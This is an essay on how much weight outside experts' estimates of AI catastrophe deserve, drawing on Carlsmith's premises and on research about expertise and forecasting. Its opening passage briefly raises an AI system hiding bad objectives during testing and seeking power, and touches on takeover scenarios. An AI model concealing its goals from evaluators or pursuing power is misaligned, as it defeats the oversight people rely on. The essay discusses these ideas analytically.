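Premise 3 is mostly about engineering. Developers train a system until it performs well, without directly controlling or fully understanding its objectives, and a system with bad objectives might hide them during testing. Computer security specialists have long thought about that second problem. But the premise also draws on a philosophical idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power would help agents achieve almost any of a wide range of goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences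 of this thesis don't establish a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related point that earlier critics had shown how little formal support there was for the general claim. A philosopher who has worked on these arguments therefore has relevant knowledge that many AI engineers lack.

From premise 4 onwards, the behaviour of governments and companies matters as much as that of AI. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, so the premise is true only if people fail to respond to them properly. His pessimism comes partly from the record of international cooperation on climate change, which political scientists know much more about than he does. Premise 5 then requires an enormous step from a trillion dollars of damage, which he notes is roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, to the end of human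 power. Whether one leads to the other is mostly a question of security, biology and politics.

Premise 6 is a question of ethics. When the superforecasters gave it 40%, Carlsmith wrote that he was less inclined to defer to them because the question was substantially a matter of philosophy rather than forecasting. This is a fair use of the test, since superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events, and no event will show whether a future without human control would be bad. Still, Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought much about his own 95%.

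Most of the disagreement lies outside premise 6. If Carlsmith accepted the superforecasters' 40% for premise 6 and kept the rest of his figures, his overall estimate would fall from 5% to about 2%. If he instead accepted only their 5% for premise 5, it would fall to about 0.6%. According to Open Philanthropy's *Joe Carlsmith*, his doctorate is in philosophy, so premise 5 is far from his training. But he spent years working on AI risk full-time and is barely an outsider now. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

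### An economist who knows one premise

Imagine an economist who studies how firms adopt new technology. The economist has thought hard about premise 2, has read what engineers say about specialised tools, and gives it 80%. The other five figures are guesses: 40%, 30%, 40%, 20% and 40%. The product is

0.4 × **0.8** × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0031

or about 0.3%. A newspaper might report that a leading economist puts the risk at 0.3%, and the figure would sound precise. Here is what happens to it when the inputs change:

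| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Move premise 2 down to 75% or up to 85% | 0.29% or 0.33% |
| Halve or double any one guess | 0.15% or 0.61% |
| Halve all five guesses | 0.01% |
| Double all five guesses | 9.8% |

Because the figures are multiplied together, halving or doubling any one guess halves or doubles the answer. The answer is about 1,000 times as large when all five guesses are doubled as when all five are halved, and none of the doubled figures (80%, 60%, 80%, 40% and 80%) is absurd. The economist's knowledge can shift the answer by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

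Errors in the guesses might cancel out. Suppose a well-informed person's figure for each of the five premises is equally likely to be half the economist's guess or double it, and the errors are independent. The product is then off by a factor of 2 in ten cases out of sixteen, a factor of 8 in five, and a factor of 32 in one. Real errors are probably less independent, because somebody who thinks AI is overhyped will tend to guess low on every premise, and somebody who is frightened of it will tend to guess high.

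Carlsmith found much the same with his own figures. When he entered the lowest and highest values he considered plausible for each premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### What an expert on one premise can establish

Knowing a single premise well is sometimes enough to justify a low estimate, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them. If the economist had excellent evidence that premise 2 was only 1% likely to be true, the risk from this route would be at most 1%, however bad the other guesses were. Ballantyne's second defence, that the trespasser's own field settles the matter, would then succeed.

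But if the economist became certain of premise 2, the estimate would rise only from 0.31% to 0.38%. An author needs good grounds for all six premises to justify a high estimate with this argument.

The limit applies to only one route to catastrophe, so it favours sceptics less than it seems to. Carlsmith points out that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. Researchers might build these systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, and an economist would be likely to miss that possibility. His argument also leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves.

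The advantage also depends on how someone divides the question. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low. He and some other reviewers thought it was at least as natural to ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. Dividing the question that way makes a high estimate easier to support. If survival requires four things and an expert shows that one of them has only a 30% chance, the risk is at least 70%, whatever the expert thinks about the other three. When an expert in a single field gives an extreme number, the assessor should check whether it comes from knowledge of a premise or from the choice of which conditions to list.

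Multiplying the probabilities can also introduce errors. By premise 5, forecasters should be imagining a world in which AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, but many will keep imagining a world more like the present one. A long list of premises can also lower the total, because people hesitate to give any single step 98%. The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and got about 5% again, but this wasn't much of a check because he had been thinking in terms of six for so long. Splitting up an estimate is therefore more useful for finding out what its author knows than for calculating the right answer.

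### Arguments that nobody has divided

Few authors number their premises, and many leave some out. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. An assessor will often have to supply the missing premise before asking whether the author knows anything about it.

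One of the interviews was with Yann LeCun, a famous AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Part of his argument is that everyone will have a personal AI assistant that will block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He adds that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures, and that discoveries spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. LeCun is clearly an expert on what AI assistants might be able to do, and he has seen firsthand how quickly ideas spread between companies. But he has no special authority on the claim about all of history, which is a question for historians.

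The same test applies to an alarming argument. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told Fridman that guaranteeing permanent control of a superintelligent system would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He is well placed to say that nobody has done anything like that. But he also assumes that a single failure would be beyond repair, which depends on institutions' responses as well as the software. Koçak and colleagues found that he and LeCun both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Carlsmith's premise 5 concerns recovery, and neither man is a specialist in that subject.

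Nobody is an expert on the whole question. AI researchers are best qualified to judge premise 1 and much of premise 3, although many of them are unfamiliar with basic ideas in safety research. On the later premises they are often guessing, just as the economist is. So the assessor marks each part as something the author knows, something close to what the author knows, or a guess, and weighs the author's judgment on it accordingly.

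Expertise in physics bears on very little of the Nobel-winning physicist's estimate, which is a 20% chance that AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming that it matches the best humans by 2030. That assumption covers most of premise 1, where knowledge of chips and computing might have helped. Premise 6 doesn't apply, because the claim is about deaths, not the value of the future. The estimate still depends on whether such systems would attack people or help someone else do so, whether the safeguards would hold, and how anyone or anything could kill 800 million people. A physicist who has worked on nuclear weapons may know something about the last of these. For the rest, the prize is relevant only if skill at physics carries over to questions about machine learning and politics.

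## When skill in one field carries over to another

Psychologists say that transfer occurs when skill in one field or task carries over to another. Transfer is near when the two tasks are similar, such as playing tennis and playing squash, and far when they are very different, such as playing chess and commanding an army. Outside researchers who estimate AI risk usually rely on far transfer.

For most of history, educated people assumed that skill learned in one field would carry over to very different ones (far transfer). Plato wanted statesmen to study arithmetic because he thought it made even dull people quicker, and European schools later taught Latin and Greek partly to train the mind. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes how psychologists turned against the idea. In the early 1900s, Edward Thorndike found that practice at estimating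 the areas of rectangles did little to improve people's estimates for rectangles of a different size and shape. Later researchers found that people who had solved one puzzle were no better at another with the same logical structure.

### Professors outside their specialism

In 1983 the psychologists Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests and explain how they would grow more food. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, describe four groups of participants: political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other regions, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

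Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions. Only the Soviet specialists backed up their solutions with long chains of argument. The chemistry professors and the undergraduates spent little time working out the problem, proposed many concrete fixes, and did not differ from each other on any of these measures.

These are differences in how people reasoned, and nobody could check whose plan would have grown more wheat. Schunn and Anderson also point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the facts to apply them. If so, a chemist who spent six months reading about Soviet farming might have done much better.

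A 1993 experiment by the psychologist Jan Maarten Schraagen suggests that researchers working outside their specialty can reason well and still miss practical problems. He asked participants to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychology professors from other areas worked as systematically as specialists in taste and the other senses, but other specialists rated the specialists' designs much higher. The professors' designs were logical but unlikely to work, for practical reasons that only specialists knew. An outsider's argument about AI can fail in the same way, so it helps to ask an engineer whether each step would work in practice.

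Schunn and Anderson ran an experiment with ten psychology professors, four of whom were memory researchers, and 30 undergraduates. Everyone used a computer simulation to investigate why people remember things better when they spread out their study. Schunn and Anderson concluded that psychologists share many general skills for designing and interpreting experiments, and that bright undergraduates lack many of these skills. The groups were small. Because all the professors were psychologists, the results are evidence that skills carry over between fairly closely related fields.

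### Basketball and marbles

These experiments do not clearly show whether the experts lacked skill or only facts. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, avoided this difficulty by giving experts the same problem twice in different forms. The experts were writers, analysts and executives at the sports network ESPN, and they forecast basketball playoff series, which go to the first team to win four games. Each expert estimated a team's chance of winning each game and its chance of winning the series. The game probabilities imply a series probability, which the researchers compared with the expert's direct estimate. The median gap was 5 percentage points for the experts and 10 for readers of a basketball blog.

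Months later, the experts answered questions about seven jars, each containing 100 marbles, some black and the rest red. In the first four problems, the share of black marbles in each jar matched the probability the expert had earlier given for a particular game. The expert had to estimate the chance that at least four marbles would be black if one were drawn from each jar. This was the same calculation they had handled well with basketball, but their average inconsistency doubled. Those who had been consistent about basketball were only slightly more likely to be consistent about marbles.

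In the last problem, every jar held 95 black marbles. Most of the experts put the chance of drawing at least four black marbles at 95%. The correct answer is

Σ C(7, *k*) × 0.95^*k* × 0.05^(7−*k*), summed from *k* = 4 to 7, ≈ 0.9998

or about 99.98%. The experts had apparently learned how playoff series tend to go, without learning how probabilities combine. There are other possible explanations, since they had come up with the game probabilities themselves but were shown the marbles, and some may have thought that one game's result affects the next. Still, an AI-risk estimate also combines the probabilities of several steps, and a record of sensible forecasts in a familiar field doesn't show that someone can do this in an unfamiliar one.

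Some experiments have had more encouraging results, but they haven't held up well. Green and colleagues describe one in which professional footballers played a card game that rewards unpredictability, as penalty kicks do. The original researchers reported that the footballers played almost perfectly. Another economist reached the opposite conclusion from the same data, and when a different team tested other professionals, those players did as badly as anyone. Results for chess grandmasters conflict even more sharply. In a game where a player who reasons backwards from the end would stop immediately, all 26 grandmasters in one study stopped and all 16 in another played on. Those who played on didn't necessarily reason badly, because both players can earn more in this game by cooperating, which is never true in chess.

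*Acquiring Expertise in Science* cites research in which experts transferred their knowledge better than novices did, at least on simple problems. But researchers still have little reliable evidence that skill at a complex task carries over to a task that looks different.

### Which kinds of training improve general reasoning

Lehman and colleagues suspected that Thorndike's successors had given up on transfer too soon. Even if rules about rectangles aren't useful elsewhere, rules for weighing evidence might be, because everyone already uses rough versions of them in daily life. They tested new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, then retested 77 in law, 87 in medicine, 24 in psychology and 18 in chemistry two years later.

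Some questions were about chance. For example, why does the best batter in baseball often have an average of about .450 after two weeks, when nobody has ever finished a season that high? (The early figure may just be luck.) Others were about causes. If crime has fallen by 12% under an unpopular police chief, what would most weaken the mayor's claim that the chief is competent? (Crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.)

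A third set tested conditional reasoning, the logic of "if … then" rules. In one question, an airport official has to make sure that every passenger entering the country has been vaccinated against cholera. Each passenger has a form with "entering" or "in transit" on one side and a list of vaccinations on the other. The official sees four forms, showing "in transit", "entering", "cholera and hepatitis" and "typhoid", and needs to turn over "entering" and "typhoid". People often forget the "typhoid" form, which might belong to someone who is entering without a cholera vaccination.

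Psychology and medical students improved substantially on the questions about chance and causes, while law and chemistry students did not. Psychology, medical and law students also improved at conditional reasoning, but chemistry students did not. All four groups improved slightly at verbal reasoning, so the differences weren't simply due to some students maturing faster.

A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles compared first-year students with a separate group of third-year students. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly, adjusted for their admission test scores.

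| Students | Chance and causes, first year | Chance and causes, third year | Conditional, first year | Conditional, third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists in social-science areas | 40.5% | 64.2% | 32.7% | 51.6% |
| Psychologists in natural-science areas | 47.4% | 36.1% | 53.3% | 36.1% |
| Chemists | 29.0% | 33.8% | 39.3% | 31.3% |

The declines could easily be due to chance, especially among the natural-science psychologists, who numbered only eight in the first year and nine in the third. But the gains appeared only among psychologists who study people's everyday behaviour. Lehman and colleagues think students learn these rules by using them constantly on messy problems with many causes. Chemistry students deal mostly with causes that always produce their effects, so they get little practice with them.

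Teaching logic directly seems less useful. In earlier experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe, neither an intensive lesson on conditional rules nor a whole course in logic helped people solve problems like the airport one, but brief instruction in how obligations work did. Even short, abstract lessons in statistics improved people's reasoning about everyday events.

This is the best evidence of far transfer that applies to AI risk. Suppose companies adopt a new safety test and AI accidents become rarer. As with the police chief question, someone has to ask whether accidents also became rarer at companies that didn't adopt it. A psychologist or epidemiologist is likely to think of this. An economist who works with data probably would too, although Lehman and colleagues didn't test economists.

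The study didn't include physicists either. Much of physics resembles chemistry in this respect, but some physicists spend their careers looking for faint signals in noisy data, so the assessor should find out what kind of physics someone does. The gains were also limited. After two years of training, the most improved group in Los Angeles still got more than a third of the questions about chance and causes wrong.

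### When to trust an expert's intuition

Many estimates of AI risk come from intuition rather than explicit reasoning about chance and causes. The author has thought about the subject for a long time, and 20% feels right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when such intuitions deserve trust. They expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions without comparing options, whereas Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers. Results from the training school later showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

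Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable clues about what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in a unit for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's rise, the price would already reflect it. An environment can meet that condition and still involve a lot of chance. In poker, for example, good players win more over time even though they lose many hands.

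Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already found a similar pattern across occupations. Researchers who studied astronomers or chess players tended to admire experts, and those who studied clinical psychologists tended to distrust them. Shanteau thought both were right about the experts they had studied, and that what mattered most was the task. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

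| How well experts perform | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Well | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Badly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Well at some tasks and badly at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

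Physicists and mathematicians are among the experts who perform well, but this is based on their work in physics and mathematics. Most of the occupations where experts do badly involve predicting how people will behave, as much of the AI-risk question does. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally good at some tasks and bad at others. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap.

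Long-range AI risk meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Nobody knows which signs reliably come before an AI catastrophe, because there hasn't been one, and future systems may differ greatly from today's. Any feedback would take decades. AI engineers are in much the same position as outsiders. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged. The hundreds of fires they have seen would not have taught them what will happen to this building.

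Engineers do better on narrower questions. Those who train and test language models every day find out within hours or days whether a guess about a model's behaviour was right. Their hunch that a particular safety test will be easy to cheat therefore deserves a lot of trust, unlike a hunch about the year 2050.

The two conditions apply to intuitions rather than to arguments or calculations. If the Nobel-winning physicist shows how much electricity a plan would need, readers can have the calculation checked without relying on the physicist's intuition. The conditions apply equally to reassuring and alarming intuitions, because someone who feels that the danger is negligible has had no more feedback than someone who feels that it is grave. Kahneman and Klein also found confidence to be an unreliable sign that an intuition is correct.

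### How political experts did at prediction

Kahneman and Klein relied partly on the work of Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years scoring experts' predictions and published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes about 280 volunteers, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made some 28,000 predictions about matters such as elections, inflation and war. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

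The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. A rule that always predicted more of the same slightly beat the average expert, and formal statistical models did better still. The experts easily beat a group of undergraduates, though people who cite the study to dismiss all experts tend to omit this.

Specialists were no more accurate on questions inside their field than outside it. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review on an investment website, that well-informed professionals commenting on unfamiliar regions did about as well as the specialists, and that the specialists were more prone to predict dramatic changes that never came. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that accuracy stops improving once a person knows about as much as an attentive reader of a good newspaper. They describe the extra predictive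 value of a doctorate or Nobel Prize as "not zero but it is disconcertingly close to zero".

These results are encouraging for outside researchers. If deep knowledge of a country added so little to predictions about it, a lack of deep knowledge of AI may not be much of a handicap in predicting what governments and companies will do with it. But this applies only to outsiders who know at least as much about AI as an attentive newspaper reader knows about politics. For those who know less, the undergraduates' scores are the more relevant comparison.

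The economist Bryan Caplan objected on the economics website Econlib (2005) that Tetlock's questions made experts look worse than they are. Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy, which removed most of the subjects on which they agree and are usually right. Collins adds that a choice of three sensible answers helps a random guesser by excluding absurd predictions, such as the economy growing by a million per cent. Both points are fair, but AI risk is the sort of question on which experts disagree, and neither point explains why the experts did worse than a rule that predicts more of the same.

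The rule of predicting "more of the same" would be hard to apply to AI risk. It could mean predicting that humanity keeps surviving, or that AI keeps improving as fast as it has in recent years, and the estimate depends on what happens if both trends continue until they conflict. Statistical models are no easier to apply, because AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

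Style of thinking predicted accuracy much better than credentials did. Tetlock took the names for two styles from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere, like simple explanations, and often call events certain or impossible. Foxes use many ideas, doubt grand theories, and say "however" a lot. As a group, hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better and sometimes beat the rule that predicted more of the same, though never by much.

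Hedgehogs also responded much more to being right than to being wrong, while foxes responded about equally to both. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an event would be if their view of the world was right and how likely if a rival view was right. This let him calculate how much they ought to adjust their confidence in their own view afterwards. Foxes made 59% of the required adjustment when events went against them and 60% when events went their way. For hedgehogs, the figures were 19% and 80%.

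LeCompte also reports that people who forecast well in their own field tended to do well in others. This is the most direct evidence that forecasting skill transfers between fields. But it comes from a brief secondary summary, and all the fields were within politics and economics.

An assessor can look for these habits in an AI-risk estimate. One author may argue that more intelligent species always displace less intelligent ones, and another that every panic about technology has turned out to be wrong. Either could be right, but an author whose whole case rests on one such idea is reasoning like a hedgehog. Hedgehogs did especially badly with long-range forecasts in their own specialism, perhaps because knowing more facts gave them more ways to defend their theory. They are also easy to find, because the most overconfident experts in the study tended to be the most prominent in the media.

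Foxes, however, tend to give too much probability to detailed scenarios. When Tetlock split the question of whether Canada would break up into such scenarios, experts' probabilities added up to 158% on average. The foxes' totals averaged 209%, because they could imagine how almost anything might happen. Adjusting the totals to 100% left the foxes' forecasts about as inaccurate as the hedgehogs'. An open-minded author who has spent weeks imagining ways for AI to kill everyone may therefore overestimate the risk. Imagining in detail how everything turns out well can lead to an estimate that is too low.

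Tetlock has complained about people who use his book as an excuse to ignore experts. Some campaigners cited it that way during the Brexit debate. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called this a somewhat dangerous misreading. The book justifies less confidence in experts' long-range predictions, but it gives no reason to think an uninformed person would predict better.

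### Feeling like an expert

Tetlock concluded that, beyond a basic level, knowing more about world politics raises experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Other psychologists have looked for the same effect in how people judge their own knowledge.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with a list of financial terms, some of which were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim to recognise the invented terms, even when warned that some terms were fake. In another experiment, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz to make them feel knowledgeable. Those people were then more likely to claim familiarity with towns that don't exist.

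In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, then to write out an explanation and rate themselves again. Educated people judged themselves fairly accurately on everyday topics but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their college subject, because they had forgotten many of the details without noticing. A physicist who took a course on neural networks in the 1990s could easily make this mistake about AI.

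The invented-terms result is mainly about people who feel like experts. In *Does Expertise Protect Against Overclaiming False Knowledge?* (2024), the same team, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, reported that people who actually knew more about a subject were modestly less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. The risk of overclaiming is therefore greatest for people who feel like experts on a subject but know little about it. That may include a distinguished researcher who has just started writing about AI, or an AI engineer who has just started writing about geopolitics.

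### What each background plausibly contributes

The table applies this evidence to six backgrounds. "None" means that no study described here tests the entry, even indirectly. The entry may still be true, but the assessor should treat it as a guess.

| Background | What plausibly carries over | Evidence | What probably doesn't | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises | None | A reliable feel for probabilities in an unfamiliar setting | Indirect: statisticians who trusted their intuition chose poor sample sizes (Kahneman and Klein) |
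| Physics | Calculating physical limits, such as the energy an AI system would need | None | Reasoning about messy social causes, unless the person works with noisy data | Indirect: two years of chemistry training had no effect (Lehman and colleagues) |
| Economics | Separating causes from coincidences in data | Indirect: training in psychology and medicine helped (Lehman and colleagues) | Accurate predictions about politics and the economy | Direct: economists were among Tetlock's experts (Gardner and Tetlock) |
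| Philosophy | Finding hidden premises and ambiguous terms | None | Better everyday reasoning from studying formal logic | Indirect: a whole course in logic didn't help students (Lehman and colleagues) |
| History | Knowing how people responded to earlier technologies | None | Accurate long-range predictions | Indirect: specialist knowledge added little in politics (Collins) |
| Forecasting | Cautious probabilities and a willingness to change them | Some: good forecasters also did well outside their field (LeCompte) | Accuracy about events decades away | Indirect: long-range political forecasting gives experts too little to learn from (Kahneman and Klein) |

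Each row is only a starting point, and what the assessor knows about the individual should override it. A philosopher who has spent three years testing language models has had the practice and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, at least for questions about how those models behave.

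## How forecasts about AI have turned out, by kind of forecaster

Since the 1950s, people have published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More recently, they have also given probabilities for narrower questions, such as how well a system will do on a particular test. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked against what happened to compare how AI researchers, generalist forecasters and others have done.

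### Predicted dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known early comparison in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 predictions in their database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. By their count, 62 came from experts and 33 from non-experts, and the two sets looked almost identical. Experts put AI 16 to 25 years away in 34% of their predictions, and non-experts in 39%. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody had any special expertise in predicting when AI would arrive.

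They also wrote that physicists, mathematicians and historians are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, "no matter how stellar they are in their own field". They took this claim from Kahneman's general work on expertise, not from their database, so it isn't a finding about outside researchers' AI forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that their spreadsheet had no column separating the two groups. They had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction. In that column, "expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert was relying on intuition or that a non-expert was relying on experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. The "experts" included the philosopher Nick Bostrom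 but not Marcus Hutter, who works on AI. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could spot the error only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, by the forecaster's occupation. Here "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

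| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People outside the field expected a much longer wait, but Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. The figures also can't show who was right, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. AGI researchers may have expected success soon because of what they knew, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it.

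*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and a third researcher, concluded that models tend to beat expert judgement. The most influential model since then seems to have been right about what drives AI progress but wrong about the date. In 2020 the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly developers were gaining access to that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Cotra was right that progress would come from larger data centres and steadily better algorithms, and most of the critics who disputed those assumptions were wrong. But the model's estimate centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

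### The tournament's short-run questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence, because its participants gave probabilities for clearly defined events. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, covering nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

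The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

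Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

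Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
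| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had expected this in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Scored as a single forecast, the experts' 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84, and the other group's 2.3% gets 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who said 50% would get 0.25, so neither group did well on this question.

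These four outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all the scores, so a forecaster who didn't foresee this was bound to do badly on every row.

The experts matched the superforecasters overall, so if they did better on AI, they must have done worse on other subjects. They did worse on climate technology, for example. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

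In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They may have done better on AI because they knew the subject, because experts tend to expect a lot from their own field, or both. Tetlock's political specialists also tended to predict dramatic changes that never came. An AI researcher who was right about the speed of progress deserves some credit, but a reader should check whether that researcher has also predicted fast progress that didn't happen.

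### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-run danger to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither side in the dispute about AI can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

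The study can't establish whether short-run forecasting skill helps people judge long-run risk, because nobody knows yet which long-run estimates were good. It compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about 2100, and the two could be uncorrelated even if skill carries over perfectly. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 5%. All the skilled forecasters say 5%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy and estimated risk are uncorrelated, even though only the skilled forecasters were right.

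The participants were also a selected group. Most people who forecast as badly as the general public never got in, and a relationship that is clear across a whole population can nearly vanish among people of similar ability. If the correlation in the population is *ρ*, and skill varies only *u* times as much in the selected group as in the population, a standard formula gives the correlation within the group as

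*r* = *ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²)

If *ρ* were 0.5, a fairly strong correlation, and skill varied 0.3 times as much among the participants as among the public, the correlation among the participants would be only about 0.17. Luck also affects a score based on 38 questions, which would shrink the correlation further. These inputs are invented, but the large gap between the participants and the public suggests that selection mattered.

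More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and the experts at 9%. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight, but not whether anyone's estimate for 2100 is right.

### Forecasts made since the surprise

Most of the available AI forecasts made since 2022 were still too low. They are a fairer test than those made in 2022, when a forecaster could reasonably say that hardly anyone saw the boom coming.

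In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever a company leader promised in six months would take between six and eighteen months.

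The table combines some of Todd's figures with results from the expert panel LEAP and a survey of 421 people that the research group Epoch AI helped analyse. Some of the 2026 questions are still formally open, but a record score can't fall.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 14% | At least 33% by early 2026 |
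| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
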